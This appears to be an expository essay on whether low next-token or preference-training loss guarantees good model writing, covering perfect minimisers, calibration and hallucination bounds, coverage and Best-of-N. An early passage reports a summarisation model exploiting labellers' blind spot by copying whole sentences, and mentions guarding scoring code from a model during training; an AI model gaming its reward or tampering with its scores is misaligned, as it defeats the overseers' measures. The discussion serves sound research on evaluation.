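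"Low loss in the training run requires good text" is logically equivalent to "bad text gets a high loss". The second form is more useful in practice because a reviewer can take one fault at a time and work out from the training code how it would affect the loss.

Next-token loss works well against crude faults, even though the code never scores the model's own writing. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. A model that gives them all the same probability produces gibberish when sampled, and its loss on any text is $\ln(50{,}257)$, or 10.8 nats per token. Training quickly moves the weights away from that state. More generally, any probability the model gives to nonsense leaves less for the token the writer used, which raises the loss, although the rise may be too small to notice in an average.

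The loss can favor faults that are common in the training text. Suppose a thriller in the dataset contains the words "his heart pounded in his chest". A model that gives "chest" a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05 at that position, while a model that gives it 0.3 and spreads the rest over fresher endings has a loss of 1.20. Gradient descent on this passage will make the second model more like the first. This is one form of the objection by Stiennon and colleagues that likelihood rewards imitation of poor examples along with good ones.

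Training on human preferences does score text that the model wrote, but bad text receives a high loss only if the judges rate it low. The run with the reversed sign is accidental evidence that they did this for one fault, explicit text. Labellers had been told to rate such text very low, so the model learned to write it when the reversed sign rewarded low ratings.

The summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues show that a fault can survive training if judges don't penalise it. Their instructions told labellers to mark down inaccuracy and redundancy, but not copying. After training on 60,000 human judgements, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time when summarising news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written reference summaries in 96% of comparisons for the Reddit posts and 84% for the news articles.

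These victories worried the researchers, who suspected that some labellers only checked for copying, because it is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. The training had made the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only true statements, compared with 6 of each before the training. Inaccuracy, which the labellers penalised, had become much rarer, as Christiano's argument would predict, but the model now normally worked by copying, which they didn't penalise. The recorded preference of 96% was real, but it doesn't show that the model summarised better than people. This happened without a reversed sign or any tampering by the model.

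### What to inspect in a training run

A reviewer who is shown a low loss as evidence of good writing should first check the code that computes the loss to see whether it scores text from the dataset or text the model wrote. If the text comes from the dataset, the loss measures how well the model predicts that text, and the reviewer needs separate evidence about what the model writes.

The code is easy to test on cases with known answers. Given the probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25 from the first worked example, it should return 1.46 nats. To check for leaked answers, the reviewer can run it on a new passage of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. With GPT-2's vocabulary, no predictor can average less than 10.8 nats on such a passage in the long run, so a result of 3 means the model has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. For a run that uses rewards, the reviewer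 can submit one continuation that the judges liked and one that they hated, and confirm that the first gets the lower loss. Somebody with the authority to stop the run should also read samples of the model's output during the run, since an hour of reading would have revealed the problem of explicit continuations long before it showed up in any graph.

The reviewer should also ask for the loss on each source separately, so that licences and copyright pages don't lower the average for fiction, and should compare the loss on books in the training set with the loss on similar books published after the developer collected it. A large gap suggests memorisation. Searching the model's own writing for long matches with existing books will find the most blatant copying. Ahmed and colleagues counted only near-verbatim stretches of at least 100 words, which makes coincidence very unlikely but misses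 shorter borrowings, so a check on originality would need a shorter minimum length.

If the model can run programs or edit files during training, the reviewer also needs a list of everything the model has permission to change. The list should not include the reference answers, the scoring code or the place where the score is stored.

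## Working out what a perfect minimiser of next-token loss would write

Turner's idealised reading is about a model that has reached the minimum of the mathematical loss, which no real training run does. For next-token loss, we can still work out what such a model would write once we have chosen an idealisation. The simplest assumes unlimited data, unlimited computing power and a model that can represent any probability distribution over text.

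### The lowest possible loss

Suppose writers follow the words "It was raining" with "hard" 50% of the time, "again" 30% and "outside" 20%. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 2.30 + 0.2 × 2.30, or 1.26 nats. If training changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected loss falls to 1.03 nats, and no other probabilities give a lower loss.

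In general, let $p(y)$ be how often writers use token $y$ in some context, and $q(y)$ the probability the model gives it. Then

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) + \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the writers' choices, which training can't change. The second is the KL divergence, 0.23 nats in the example. Because $\log z \le z-1$ for every positive $z$, the KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities equal the writers' frequencies.

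The same is true of whole documents, because a document's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For documents of $n$ tokens, Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that

$$nL(q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where $L(q)$ is the expected loss per token, $H(p)$ is the entropy of whole documents, and $p$ and $q$ now stand for the probabilities of documents. A model therefore reaches the minimum only by matching the data distribution over whole documents. Plain sampling from it, one token at a time, would then produce every possible document exactly as often as the data distribution does.

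This removes the mismatch that *The Alignment Ceiling* describes between a loss on single tokens and judgements of whole outputs. If 90% of the detective stories in the data distribution reveal the murderer, then 90% of the detective stories that a perfect minimiser writes will too. But the formula has no term for quality, so a perfect minimiser of the loss on web text would write spam, recipes and angry comments as often as people on the web do.

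The assumption of unlimited data matters because, on a finite training set, the model with the lowest possible loss is one that has memorised everything. If the set contains a million different documents, that model gives each a probability of one in a million, so its loss is 13.8 nats per document. For a novel of 118,000 tokens, that is about 0.0001 nats per token. Sampling from this model produces only copies of those documents. The data distribution therefore has to be a source wider than the training set, one that could go on producing new documents forever.

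### How much of the output would be good

Suppose 1% of the documents in the data distribution are good by whatever standard the judges chose. Then 1% of a perfect minimiser's unprompted samples are good too.

A prompt can raise that share. Suppose good documents are 50 times as likely as other documents to begin with a particular prompt. By Bayes' rule, the share of good documents among those that begin this way is

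$$\frac{0.01\times 50}{0.01\times 50+0.99\times 1}\approx 0.34$$

A perfect minimiser continues the prompt as documents containing it do, so about 34% of its continuations make good documents. For that share to reach 50%, the prompt would have to be 99 times more likely to appear in good documents than in others. For it to reach 91%, the prompt would have to be 1,000 times more likely.

These ratios depend on who uses the words in the corpus. People who write masterpieces rarely begin with "What follows is a masterpiece", and those who do begin that way may be worse writers than average, so the phrase may be a poor start to a prompt. We need experiments to tell whether people can find good prompts for actual models.

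The model's own output also counts as evidence about the document. Suppose the model starts from the 34% prompt and samples a clumsy first paragraph, of a kind ten times as common in other documents as in good ones. The chance that the finished document is good falls to 50/(50 + 990), or about 5%. A perfect minimiser carries on in the same style, since that is what usually follows such a paragraph, whereas a human novelist would probably rewrite it.

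So the idealised reading is false for a corpus of mixed quality, because the loss reaches its minimum while 99% of the output is bad. If the data distribution contains only good novels, the reading is true, but only because the person who selected the novels supplied the standard of quality.

### The likeliest text and the typical text

Even a perfect minimiser supplies only probabilities, so somebody must still choose a decoding method. Searching for the most probable text would make sense if a good model gave good text the highest probability.

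Even a perfect model's most likely output can look nothing like the data it models. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely run of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which has a probability of $0.6^{100}$, or about $6.5\times10^{-23}$. Any particular run with 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less likely, but there are so many runs with roughly 60 heads that the number of heads falls between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time.

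The single most likely document on the web is probably a blank page or a standard error message, since thousands of sites share those and every good essay is different. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) describes a case from translation. If half the translators of a German sentence write "I will begin" and half write "I will start", a well-trained model has to give each verb about half the probability. Both translations are correct, but each looks doubtful if one treats probability as a measure of quality.

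Dinh and Niehues measured how serious this is for Tower Instruct, a translation model with 7 billion weights. Across nine language pairs, the correlation between the probability of its translations and their quality was only 0.15 to 0.18. When they added a component that scores each word independently, so that several words can all score highly, the correlation rose to between 0.39 and 0.57. The quality scores came from an automatic metric, so the correlations might be somewhat different with scores from human judges.

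Researchers ran into this problem when they searched for likely text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with 32 candidates produced a sentence about a study and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With 64 or more, the search ended the text immediately. In the same year, Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most likely output of a translation model was often empty.

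Plain sampling from GPT-2 failed in the opposite way. Unicorns turned into "Bolivian Cavalleros", and the text soon became incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the excessive total probability given to the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens at each step. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. For "So long and thanks for", with a total of 0.9, it would keep "all", "the" and "your" with probabilities of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, and it would never choose "that".

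Incoherence under plain sampling must come from errors in the model, because plain sampling from a perfect minimiser reproduces the data distribution. Repetitive or empty output from a search for the most likely text could also come from model errors, such as GPT-2's tendency to make a phrase more probable each time it was repeated. But it could also come from the search itself, because the most likely output can be untypical even when the model has no faults, as in the coin example.

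Current chatbots rarely show these loops. Their developers generally sample from post-trained models rather than search for the most likely text. If a model has memorised its training data, searching can reproduce that data instead of producing loops. For example, beam search on Llama 3.1 70B reproduced a whole Harry Potter novel.

People sometimes blame the loss for problems caused by the decoding method. In the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) argue that greedy decoding and the accumulation of errors both follow from next-token prediction. They are right that greedy decoding is short-sighted. Suppose a story begins with "The" 60% of the time and "It" 40%, that ten equally likely words can follow "The", and that "was" follows "It" 90% of the time. Greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces a two-word opening with a probability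 of 0.06, even though "It was" has a probability of 0.36. But the person running the model chose greedy decoding, and could have sampled from the same probabilities instead. A perfect minimiser also makes no errors, so none can accumulate, though they are a real concern for models that fall short of the minimum.

### When the model cannot represent the data distribution

Turner asks which idealisation to choose, and the results so far use the most generous one. *Simulators*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, uses the same idealisation when it describes the outer objective of training on prediction as Bayes-optimal inference. Three other idealisations each drop one of the generous assumptions, and each changes what the perfect minimiser writes.

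The first assumption to drop is that the model can represent any distribution. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) fits a single bell curve to data from a mixture of several. Minimising the KL divergence, which is equivalent to minimising expected log loss, gives a wide curve with much of its probability where there are no data. Minimising either of two other measures of distance gives a narrow curve that fits one cluster well and ignores the rest.

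In a one-dimensional version, half the data come from a bell curve centred on −3 and half from one centred on +3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The single bell curve with the lowest expected loss has the same mean and variance as the data, so its centre is 0 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2. Only 2.3% of the data lie between −1 and 1, but 25% of this model's samples do. More data or longer training wouldn't help, because no other single bell curve has a lower expected loss.

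*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using trigram models, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose the corpus contains "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind" equally often. In both sentences, the model must predict the pronoun from "out of" alone. If it gives "her" a probability of $a$ and "his" the rest, it is wrong with probability $1-a$ after "She" and $a$ after "He", so its average error rate is one half whatever $a$ is. Even the best possible trigram model therefore gets the pronoun wrong half the time, although the corpus contains no such errors.

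A perfect minimiser that can represent any distribution writes no worse than its corpus. A restricted one can write worse, because it blends things that writers keep apart. For example, it might learn the vocabulary of both legal contracts and romances and give too much probability to documents that are half of each. Modern models take far more than two words of context into account, but no finite network can represent every distribution. Anyone making a claim about the minimum for an actual architecture therefore has to specify which features of good text that architecture can represent. The choice of loss also matters more when the model is restricted. Theis and colleagues point out that with a correct model and enough data, most training objectives lead to the same result, and they diverge only when the model can't match the data.

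### When computing power is limited

An unrestricted perfect minimiser might need an impossible amount of computation to produce each token. Cao and Vempala therefore ask what minimising the loss achieves for a network of limited size. They study recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a memory as they go.

The result uses a checker, a program that reads the beginning of a document and the next $k$ tokens and outputs 0 or 1. For example, it might output 1 if a character's eyes have changed colour. The checker's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations and how often it does so for the corpus's continuations of the same beginnings. An advantage of zero means the checker does not distinguish the two.

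Cao and Vempala prove that minimising next-token loss is enough to keep this advantage below any chosen level $\epsilon$ for every checker up to a given size at once. Nobody has to build the checkers or know what they check. The required model size grows with the window $k$, the size of the checkers and $1/\epsilon$, but not with document length.

The proof starts from a checker that has an advantage, $\alpha$. Anyone with this checker could improve the model by taking each continuation of $k$ tokens for which the checker outputs 1, multiplying its probability by $e^{-\alpha}$, and then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Cao and Vempala show that applying this to suitable blocks of text lowers the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ per token. For example, if the checker outputs 1 for 20% of the model's ten-token continuations and for none of the corpus's, the loss falls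 by at least 0.001 nats per token.

They then show that a slightly larger network can carry out this correction. So if moving to the slightly larger size lowers the minimum loss by less than $\epsilon^2/4k$, no checker with an advantage above $\epsilon$ can exist. The loss starts at the logarithm of the vocabulary size and can't go below zero, so it can only fall by this amount a limited number of times. This means no such checker exists for most sizes, and if a size is picked at random from a wide enough range, the probability that none exists is at least 0.9.

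The theorem partly supports the expectation that next-token training will produce coherent text. A limited model at its minimum loss can't often make errors that a small checker would notice. But a checker for quality would find good passages about as often in the model's output as in the corpus, which was 1% of the time in the earlier example. If the tolerance $\epsilon$ is 0.05, even a model that never writes a good continuation satisfies the theorem when good continuations make up 1% of the corpus. Lowering $\epsilon$ to 0.005 would exclude that model, but the bound on the size of the network contains $1/\epsilon^4$, so it would grow by a factor of 10,000.

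The test also begins each time from human-written text in the corpus and covers only the next $k$ tokens, so a guarantee for a whole novel would need $k$ to be about 118,000. The upper bound on the number of steps the network takes grows exponentially with $k$. Leaving out the constants, it exceeds $10^{4000}$ for ten tokens and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, though Cao and Vempala think that some kinds of data would need far fewer steps. They leave open how much training data the method requires. Their theorem covers only recurrent networks, while most current language models are transformers.

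Some documents are hard for any efficient model to predict from left to right. Cao and Vempala's example is a sentence such as "The prime factors of 8051 are 83 × 97", with numbers hundreds of digits long. A program can easily write such sentences by picking two primes, multiplying them and putting the product first. A language model has to write the product and then factor it, and cryptographers believe no efficient program on an ordinary computer can factor such numbers. A model with unlimited computing power would have zero loss on the factors, because the product determines them. An efficient model can't come close to that, and for long enough numbers its output would almost always differ from the corpus.

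A detective novel may be a little like this, since the author can decide who the murderer is before writing the first chapter, while the model has to write the clues first. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) similarly notes that a program could print a book one word at a time, although writing one usually takes many revisions. Nobody has proved that good plots are hard in the way that factoring is. The difficulty also depends on the order of the text. If the corpus gave the factors before the product, an efficient model could write the sentences easily, and writing an outline before the novel may help a model in the same way.

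### When the corpus is finite

Kalai and Vempala limit the data instead. They imagine a corpus in which every document states at most one fact and every stated fact is true. The facts are arbitrary, like what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday, so nobody can deduce one from the others. They show that a model can learn from this corpus and still have to make false statements.

The result depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that probability in real text.

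Now suppose 20% of the documents state a fact that appears in no other document. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of new documents would also state a fact that the corpus lacks. A calibrated model must therefore leave about 20% of its probability for statements it has never seen. It has no way to tell which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. In the simplest version of the theorem, with probability at least 99%,

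$$\text{rate of false statements} \ge M - C - \frac{300F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where $M$ is the share of documents whose fact appears only once, $C$ measures how far the model is from calibration, $F$ and $H$ are the numbers of true and false statements that somebody could plausibly make, and $n$ is the number of documents. With a million documents, a million falsehoods for every fact, perfect calibration and $M = 0.2$, the model makes false statements at least 19.3% of the time.

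Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain why next-token training leads towards calibration. For example, the responses to which a model gives more than a certain probability might make up 70% of the corpus but only 60% of the model's output. Multiplying each of their probabilities by 7/6, and scaling the others down to compensate, would then reduce the loss by about 0.02 nats per response. A model at minimum loss has no such improvements left, provided that it can represent them. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid false statements, but it would have a very high loss on a corpus full of facts.

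This result differs from the first idealisation, in which a perfect minimiser matches a truthful corpus exactly and makes no false statements, because the corpus here is finite. With unlimited data, every fact would appear many times and $M$ would fall to zero. Matching the data distribution exactly from a finite corpus would require knowing facts that the corpus doesn't contain.

The bound depends particularly on the assumption that all unseen statements are about equally likely to turn up as facts in new text. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version with a weaker assumption, but its error term grows with the number of documents, so, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, it guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough. Neither version implies that a model must make mistakes about facts that appear often or that follow from rules, such as arithmetic. Both apply only to calibrated models,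 and post-training can reduce false statements by making a model less calibrated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers could avoid false statements completely by declining any question the database doesn't cover.

For biographies and journalism, the theorem describes a serious conflict between low loss and good text. Fiction is different because a novelist is free to invent what somebody ate for lunch. The falsehoods that spoil a novel mostly contradict its own earlier chapters, and Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict text in its context. The model can check a new sentence against that text, but it has no such way to check a claim about what a real stranger ate.

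Calibration also guarantees little about quality. Trigram models are calibrated token by token but mostly write gibberish. Even a model that gives every possible text the same probability passes the calibration test used by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues.

### Prompts that the corpus does not contain

All four idealisations start from a data distribution, and somebody has to choose it. *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?*, a post by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, shows how much freedom this leaves. He lists four descriptions of what OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to do:

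1. Predict the next word.
2. Predict the next word, supposing that the text is typical internet text from 2019.
3. Predict the next word, supposing that the text is a random sample from the training dataset, weighted as the developers weighted it.
4. Predict the next word, supposing that the text is a random sample from the part of the dataset that the model saw before training stopped.

The third and fourth fit the training run most closely, but they don't define how well GPT-3 does on a prompt outside the dataset. One person who replied to Kokotajlo accepted this consequence, saying that we can ask what training signal the model would have received on such a prompt, but that it actually received none.

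Minimising the expected loss doesn't determine what a model writes in contexts that have zero probability in the data distribution, because the loss weights each context by that probability. Two models could agree on everything the corpus might contain and both reach the minimum, while one answers an unprecedented request with a fine novel and the other with gibberish. Many different models are therefore perfect minimisers, and the loss fails Hubinger's 2020 definition if any one of them behaves badly.

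A detailed request for a new novel may be a prompt that no document in the corpus begins with, in which case the loss on that corpus doesn't define a best continuation. We can define one by choosing a wider data distribution that gives the prompt some probability, such as everything people on the internet might have written in 2019. But nobody can check that choice against the training run, and two reasonable choices could give different continuations.

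In the discussion under Turner's post, Christiano suggested a practical way to guess what a real model will do with a new prompt. He assumes GPT-3 has certain knowledge and reasoning abilities, then asks how something with those limits would best predict the next token in the training distribution. He called this a best guess that generally works well, and acknowledged that it depends on uncertain facts about what language models can learn. Someone applying his method to a request for a great novel would ask what usually follows such a request in the training text, which might be a novel or a forum reply telling the person to write it themselves.

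## Checking what a nearly minimal loss guarantees

A perfect minimiser of next-token loss writes like its data distribution, but developers stop training when the budget or the data runs out, with the loss still above the minimum. A model that comes very close to the minimum does not necessarily write very nearly like its corpus, at least if "very close" refers to the average loss per token that developers usually report.

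### A model that writes gibberish 99% of the time

Suppose the corpus contains only good stories, each 1,000 tokens long. For each new document, a model has a 1% chance of sampling from exactly the same distribution as the corpus and a 99% chance of writing gibberish. Theis and colleagues describe a mixture like this for images and credit the argument to van den Oord and Dambre.

Let $p(y)$ be the probability of story $y$ under the corpus and $q(y)$ its probability under the gibberish. The mixture gives the story a probability of at least $0.01\,p(y)$, so

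$$-\log\big[0.01\,p(y)+0.99\,q(y)\big]\le -\log p(y)+\log 100$$

The mixture's loss on a whole story is therefore at most $\ln 100$, or 4.61 nats, above that of a perfect minimiser. Over 1,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0046 nats per token. If the perfect minimiser's loss is 2 nats per token, the mixture's is at most 2.0046, and its perplexity is at most 7.42 instead of 7.39. The 4.61-nat bound doesn't depend on the document's length, so for a novel of 118,000 tokens the difference is at most 0.00004 nats per token.

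If the model recites excellent stories from memory 99% of the time instead of writing gibberish, its loss also rises by at most 0.0046 nats per token. Two models can therefore have almost the same loss even though one writes gibberish 99% of the time and the other writes excellent stories 99% of the time.

The gibberish matters much less if somebody gives the model the beginning of a real story. The opening is evidence about which part of the mixture is writing, and the model's next prediction takes it into account. Suppose the good part predicts real text better than the gibberish part by 2 nats per token. After $n$ tokens of a real story, the weight on the good part is

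$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+99e^{-2n}}$$

| Tokens of real text | Weight on the good part |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 5 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 99.99998% |

Ten tokens are about the length of a short sentence. Theis and colleagues make the same point about filling in the missing part of a picture. The mixture does this almost as well as the good model alone, even though 99% of the pictures it generates from scratch are noise. The checkers in Cao and Vempala's theorem also start from human-written text, so they would rarely catch this model writing gibberish.

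The recovery also explains why the average loss is so low. The first token of each story accounts for 1.94 of the 4.61 nats, and the first four together account for 4.57. The mixture predicts the other 996 tokens almost perfectly. A graph of the loss at each position would show the problem. Gradient descent would probably correct such a large error at the start of every document, so training is unlikely to produce this exact model. But the example shows that average loss alone is not enough to infer the quality of a model's output.

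Without a real opening, a user can still get good text by sampling many outputs and keeping the best, which is called Best-of-N. If each output has a 99% chance of being gibberish, the chance that 300 outputs are all gibberish is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so a perfect judge would find a good story about 95% of the time. If only 1% of the documents in the corpus were good, one output in 10,000 would be good, and the judge would need about 30,000 outputs to have the same chance of finding one.

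### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a quantity that predicts when Best-of-N will work. They consider a model that responds to a prompt $x$. For each response $y$ in the data, they compare its probability under the data distribution, $p(y\mid x)$, with the probability $\hat p(y\mid x)$ that the model gives it. The coverage profile is the share of responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too improbable:

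$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\hat p(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

A low value is good, despite the name. It means the model gives nearly every response in the data enough probability that roughly $N$ draws have a fair chance of finding it. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, this value determines how far Best-of-N falls short of a chosen standard of success.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the same ratio. The coverage profile contains more information, because models with the same average can miss different amounts of the data. Suppose one model responds to every prompt with gibberish 99% of the time and like the data 1% of the time. A second, patchy model responds exactly like the data to 95% of prompts, but on the other 5% it makes the right responses $10^{40}$ times too improbable. The logarithm of $10^{40}$ is 92.1, and 5% of that is 4.61,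 so both models have the same KL divergence and the same expected loss. If every response in the data is good, their success rates are:

| Number of draws | Gibberish model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 300 | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 95% |

The patchy model is better for someone who reads only one response, but the model that mostly writes gibberish is better for someone who can draw 1,000 responses and score them with an automatic judge. Both models have the same loss, so the loss can't be used to choose between them.

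It does, however, set a limit on how bad coverage can be. Suppose a share $c$ of the responses are at least $N$ times too improbable. Together they add at least $c\ln N$ to the KL divergence. The model may give the other responses too much probability, but since its probabilities can't sum to more than 1, this can reduce the divergence by at most $c$. The KL divergence is therefore at least $c(\ln N-1)$, which rearranges to the bound that Chen and colleagues prove for $N$ greater than $e$:

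$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\log(N/e)}$$

For the patchy model with $N=10^{40}$, the bound gives 5.05%, and the true value is 5%. For the gibberish model with $N=300$, the bound gives 98%, and the true value is zero. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees good coverage with enough draws, but the number of draws the guarantee requires can be far larger than the number a user needs.

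### How length changes the guarantee

KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response, so this guarantee gets weaker for longer texts. Suppose a model predicts perfectly except that, at each token, it has a 1% chance of picking a token at random from the whole vocabulary. Its loss is at most 0.01 nats per token above the minimum, which is only about twice the gibberish model's excess on stories of 1,000 tokens. But a story of that length will contain about ten random tokens. About one story in 23,000 will have none, so Best-of-300 finds a story without random tokens about 1.3% of the time. For a novel, the chance that a draft has none is about 1 in $10^{515}$.

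A model with a low loss per token can therefore still produce a few documents that go completely wrong, or make small errors in every document. Repeated sampling helps with the first problem but not much with the second. An editor would rather have the second, because deleting ten stray words is much easier than fixing a page of gibberish.

Chen and colleagues argue that next-token training often does better than the bound suggests. In their simplest example, the model has to learn the probability of one rare event. If one response in a thousand is a limerick, a training set of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing none. In that case, the model with the highest likelihood gives limericks a probability of zero. Its loss on the next limerick would be infinite, so its KL divergence is infinite too. Yet its coverage profile is only 0.001 for every large $N$, since limericks are the only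 responses it misses.

Their main theorem extends this idea to much richer sets of models. If a model gives a training response a probability at least $N$ times too low, its loss on that response is at least $\ln N$ higher than under the true distribution. A model that often does this can't have the lowest loss on the training set. The resulting bound on coverage improves with the number of training examples and doesn't explicitly depend on the length of the response. The KL divergence, by contrast, has to grow in proportion to length in a simple class of models they construct.

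The theorem assumes that the model can represent the data distribution, and that training finds the best model in the class for the training data. Chen and colleagues also analysed ordinary gradient descent with a simplified language model, and found that length mattered again in the worst case. Rescaling the gradients removed this dependence on length.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea by training models on a graph-reasoning task for which they could compute both the KL divergence and the coverage profile. They also measured how often at least one of $N$ responses was correct. During training, the KL divergence kept improving, while coverage sometimes got worse. The two quantities predicted this success rate about equally well for small $N$, but coverage predicted it better for large $N$. Picking the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the lowest KL divergence therefore didn't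 always give the best results. A method that compared checkpoints in a kind of tournament chose better ones. For longer problems, the KL divergence at the end of training was higher, but coverage was about the same.

This supports the idea that a base model with a poor one-shot success rate can be a good starting point for post-training, but the experiment was on graphs, where an answer is right or wrong. For ordinary text, nobody can calculate the coverage profile directly, because that requires the true probability of each response. The theory also assumes that good responses are already in the data. If only 10% of the responses in the data are good, missing 1% of all responses could mean missing 10% of the good ones.

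### Low loss on a wrong answer

A model can have a low loss on a text and still get the important part of it wrong. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues show this with a simple task in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026). A model reads a string of zeros and ones, followed by a stop symbol, and must then copy the string.

Veličković and colleagues prove that, for a large class of transformers, a model that can confidently copy strings of some pattern, however long they get, must copy other long strings incorrectly. The proof relies on an earlier result that changing one bit in a long enough input hardly changes such a model's predictions. For example, if the model confidently copies 10,000 zeros, it will also write 10,000 zeros when one bit of the input is a one.

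That makes the copy wrong, but the mistake barely affects the average loss. If the model gives 9,999 bits a probability of 0.9999 each and the changed bit a probability of 0.001, the mean loss is about 0.0008 nats per bit. As the string gets longer and the model more confident, the mean approaches zero, although every copy is still wrong. The gradient from these examples also shrinks towards zero, so training does little to correct the error.

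The researchers checked this with a small transformer trained on the task and with Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They compared a string of 0s with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the two losses moved closer together, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted a line break too early.

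A similar problem could affect a detective novel. If a model gives the murderer's name a probability of one in a million at the moment of the revelation, the loss on that token is 13.8 nats. Over 118,000 tokens, this raises the mean loss by 0.00012 nats. Slightly unusual adjectives on every page would affect the loss far more, even though a reader would notice them much less than the mistake about the murderer.

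### Confidence and accuracy

Next-token loss depends on a model's confidence as well as on which answer it considers most likely. To separate these, Veličković and colleagues imagine a model that answers questions with two possible answers. It always gives its preferred answer the same probability, $1-\gamma$, and that answer is correct for a share $a$ of the questions. Its average loss is

$$L=-a\log(1-\gamma)-(1-a)\log\gamma$$

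A model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident has a loss of 0.50 nats. One that is right 85% of the time and 99% confident has a loss of 0.70. If we chose the model with the lower loss, we would get the one that makes more mistakes. At 99% confidence, a model would need to be right about 89.3% of the time to match the loss of 0.50.

An underconfident model can also have a higher loss than a model that is right less often. A model that is right 80% of the time but only 60% confident has a loss of 0.59, while one that is right 75% of the time and 75% confident has a loss of 0.56.

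Whether this is a fault in the loss depends on what the model is used for. A doctor who reads the probabilities has good reason to prefer the model whose 80% predictions are right 80% of the time. But somebody who only reads the answers would do better with the overconfident model. It answers correctly 85% of the time under greedy decoding and 84% under plain sampling, compared with 80% and 68% for the other model.

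A reviewer can partly correct for this by adjusting the temperature before comparing losses. Softening the overconfident model's probabilities from 99% to 85% leaves its answers the same but lowers its loss from 0.70 to 0.42, so it now has the lower loss as well as the higher accuracy. The adjustment is less reliable for real language models, since one temperature can't correct a model that is both overconfident about plots and underconfident about spelling.

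Veličković and colleagues also looked for such reversals during training. They trained a model to determine whether the number of ones in a string was odd or even, using strings of up to 16 bits and saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of these lengths, the correlation between loss and a measure of accuracy was −0.94, so checkpoints with lower loss were almost always more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses.

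Confidence seems to have caused the difference. On familiar lengths, the model became more accurate as it became more confident, while on long strings its confident mistakes raised the loss sharply. Parity is unusually hard for transformers, so other tasks may show a smaller effect. Still, a request for a new kind of novel may also differ from the training text, in which case a low loss on ordinary novels would be weaker evidence of how well the model will handle it.

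### When lower loss has gone with better results

These examples show that a model can have a lower loss without writing better text, but they don't establish how often this happens in practice. Several studies have found a close connection between loss and quality.

In one of the best-known early studies, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion weights, on 40 billion words of social media conversation. Crowd workers chatted with different versions and judged whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. Each version's score was the average of its percentages of sensible and specific replies. Versions with lower perplexity scored higher, and perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in scores.

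The researchers asked both whether replies were sensible and whether they were specific, because asking only about sensibleness would have rewarded boring replies. A trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" gave sensible replies 70% of the time, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. None of the trivial program's replies were specific, so its average score across the two questions was 35%, compared with DialoGPT's 51%.

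The best version of Meena trained only to predict text scored 72%. A filter and better decoding raised the score to 79% without lowering the loss. People scored 86%, and Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that lower perplexity might close the gap. Their result is good evidence about short replies from versions of one chatbot, but much weaker evidence about novels, because a reply can make sense and be specific without being interesting.

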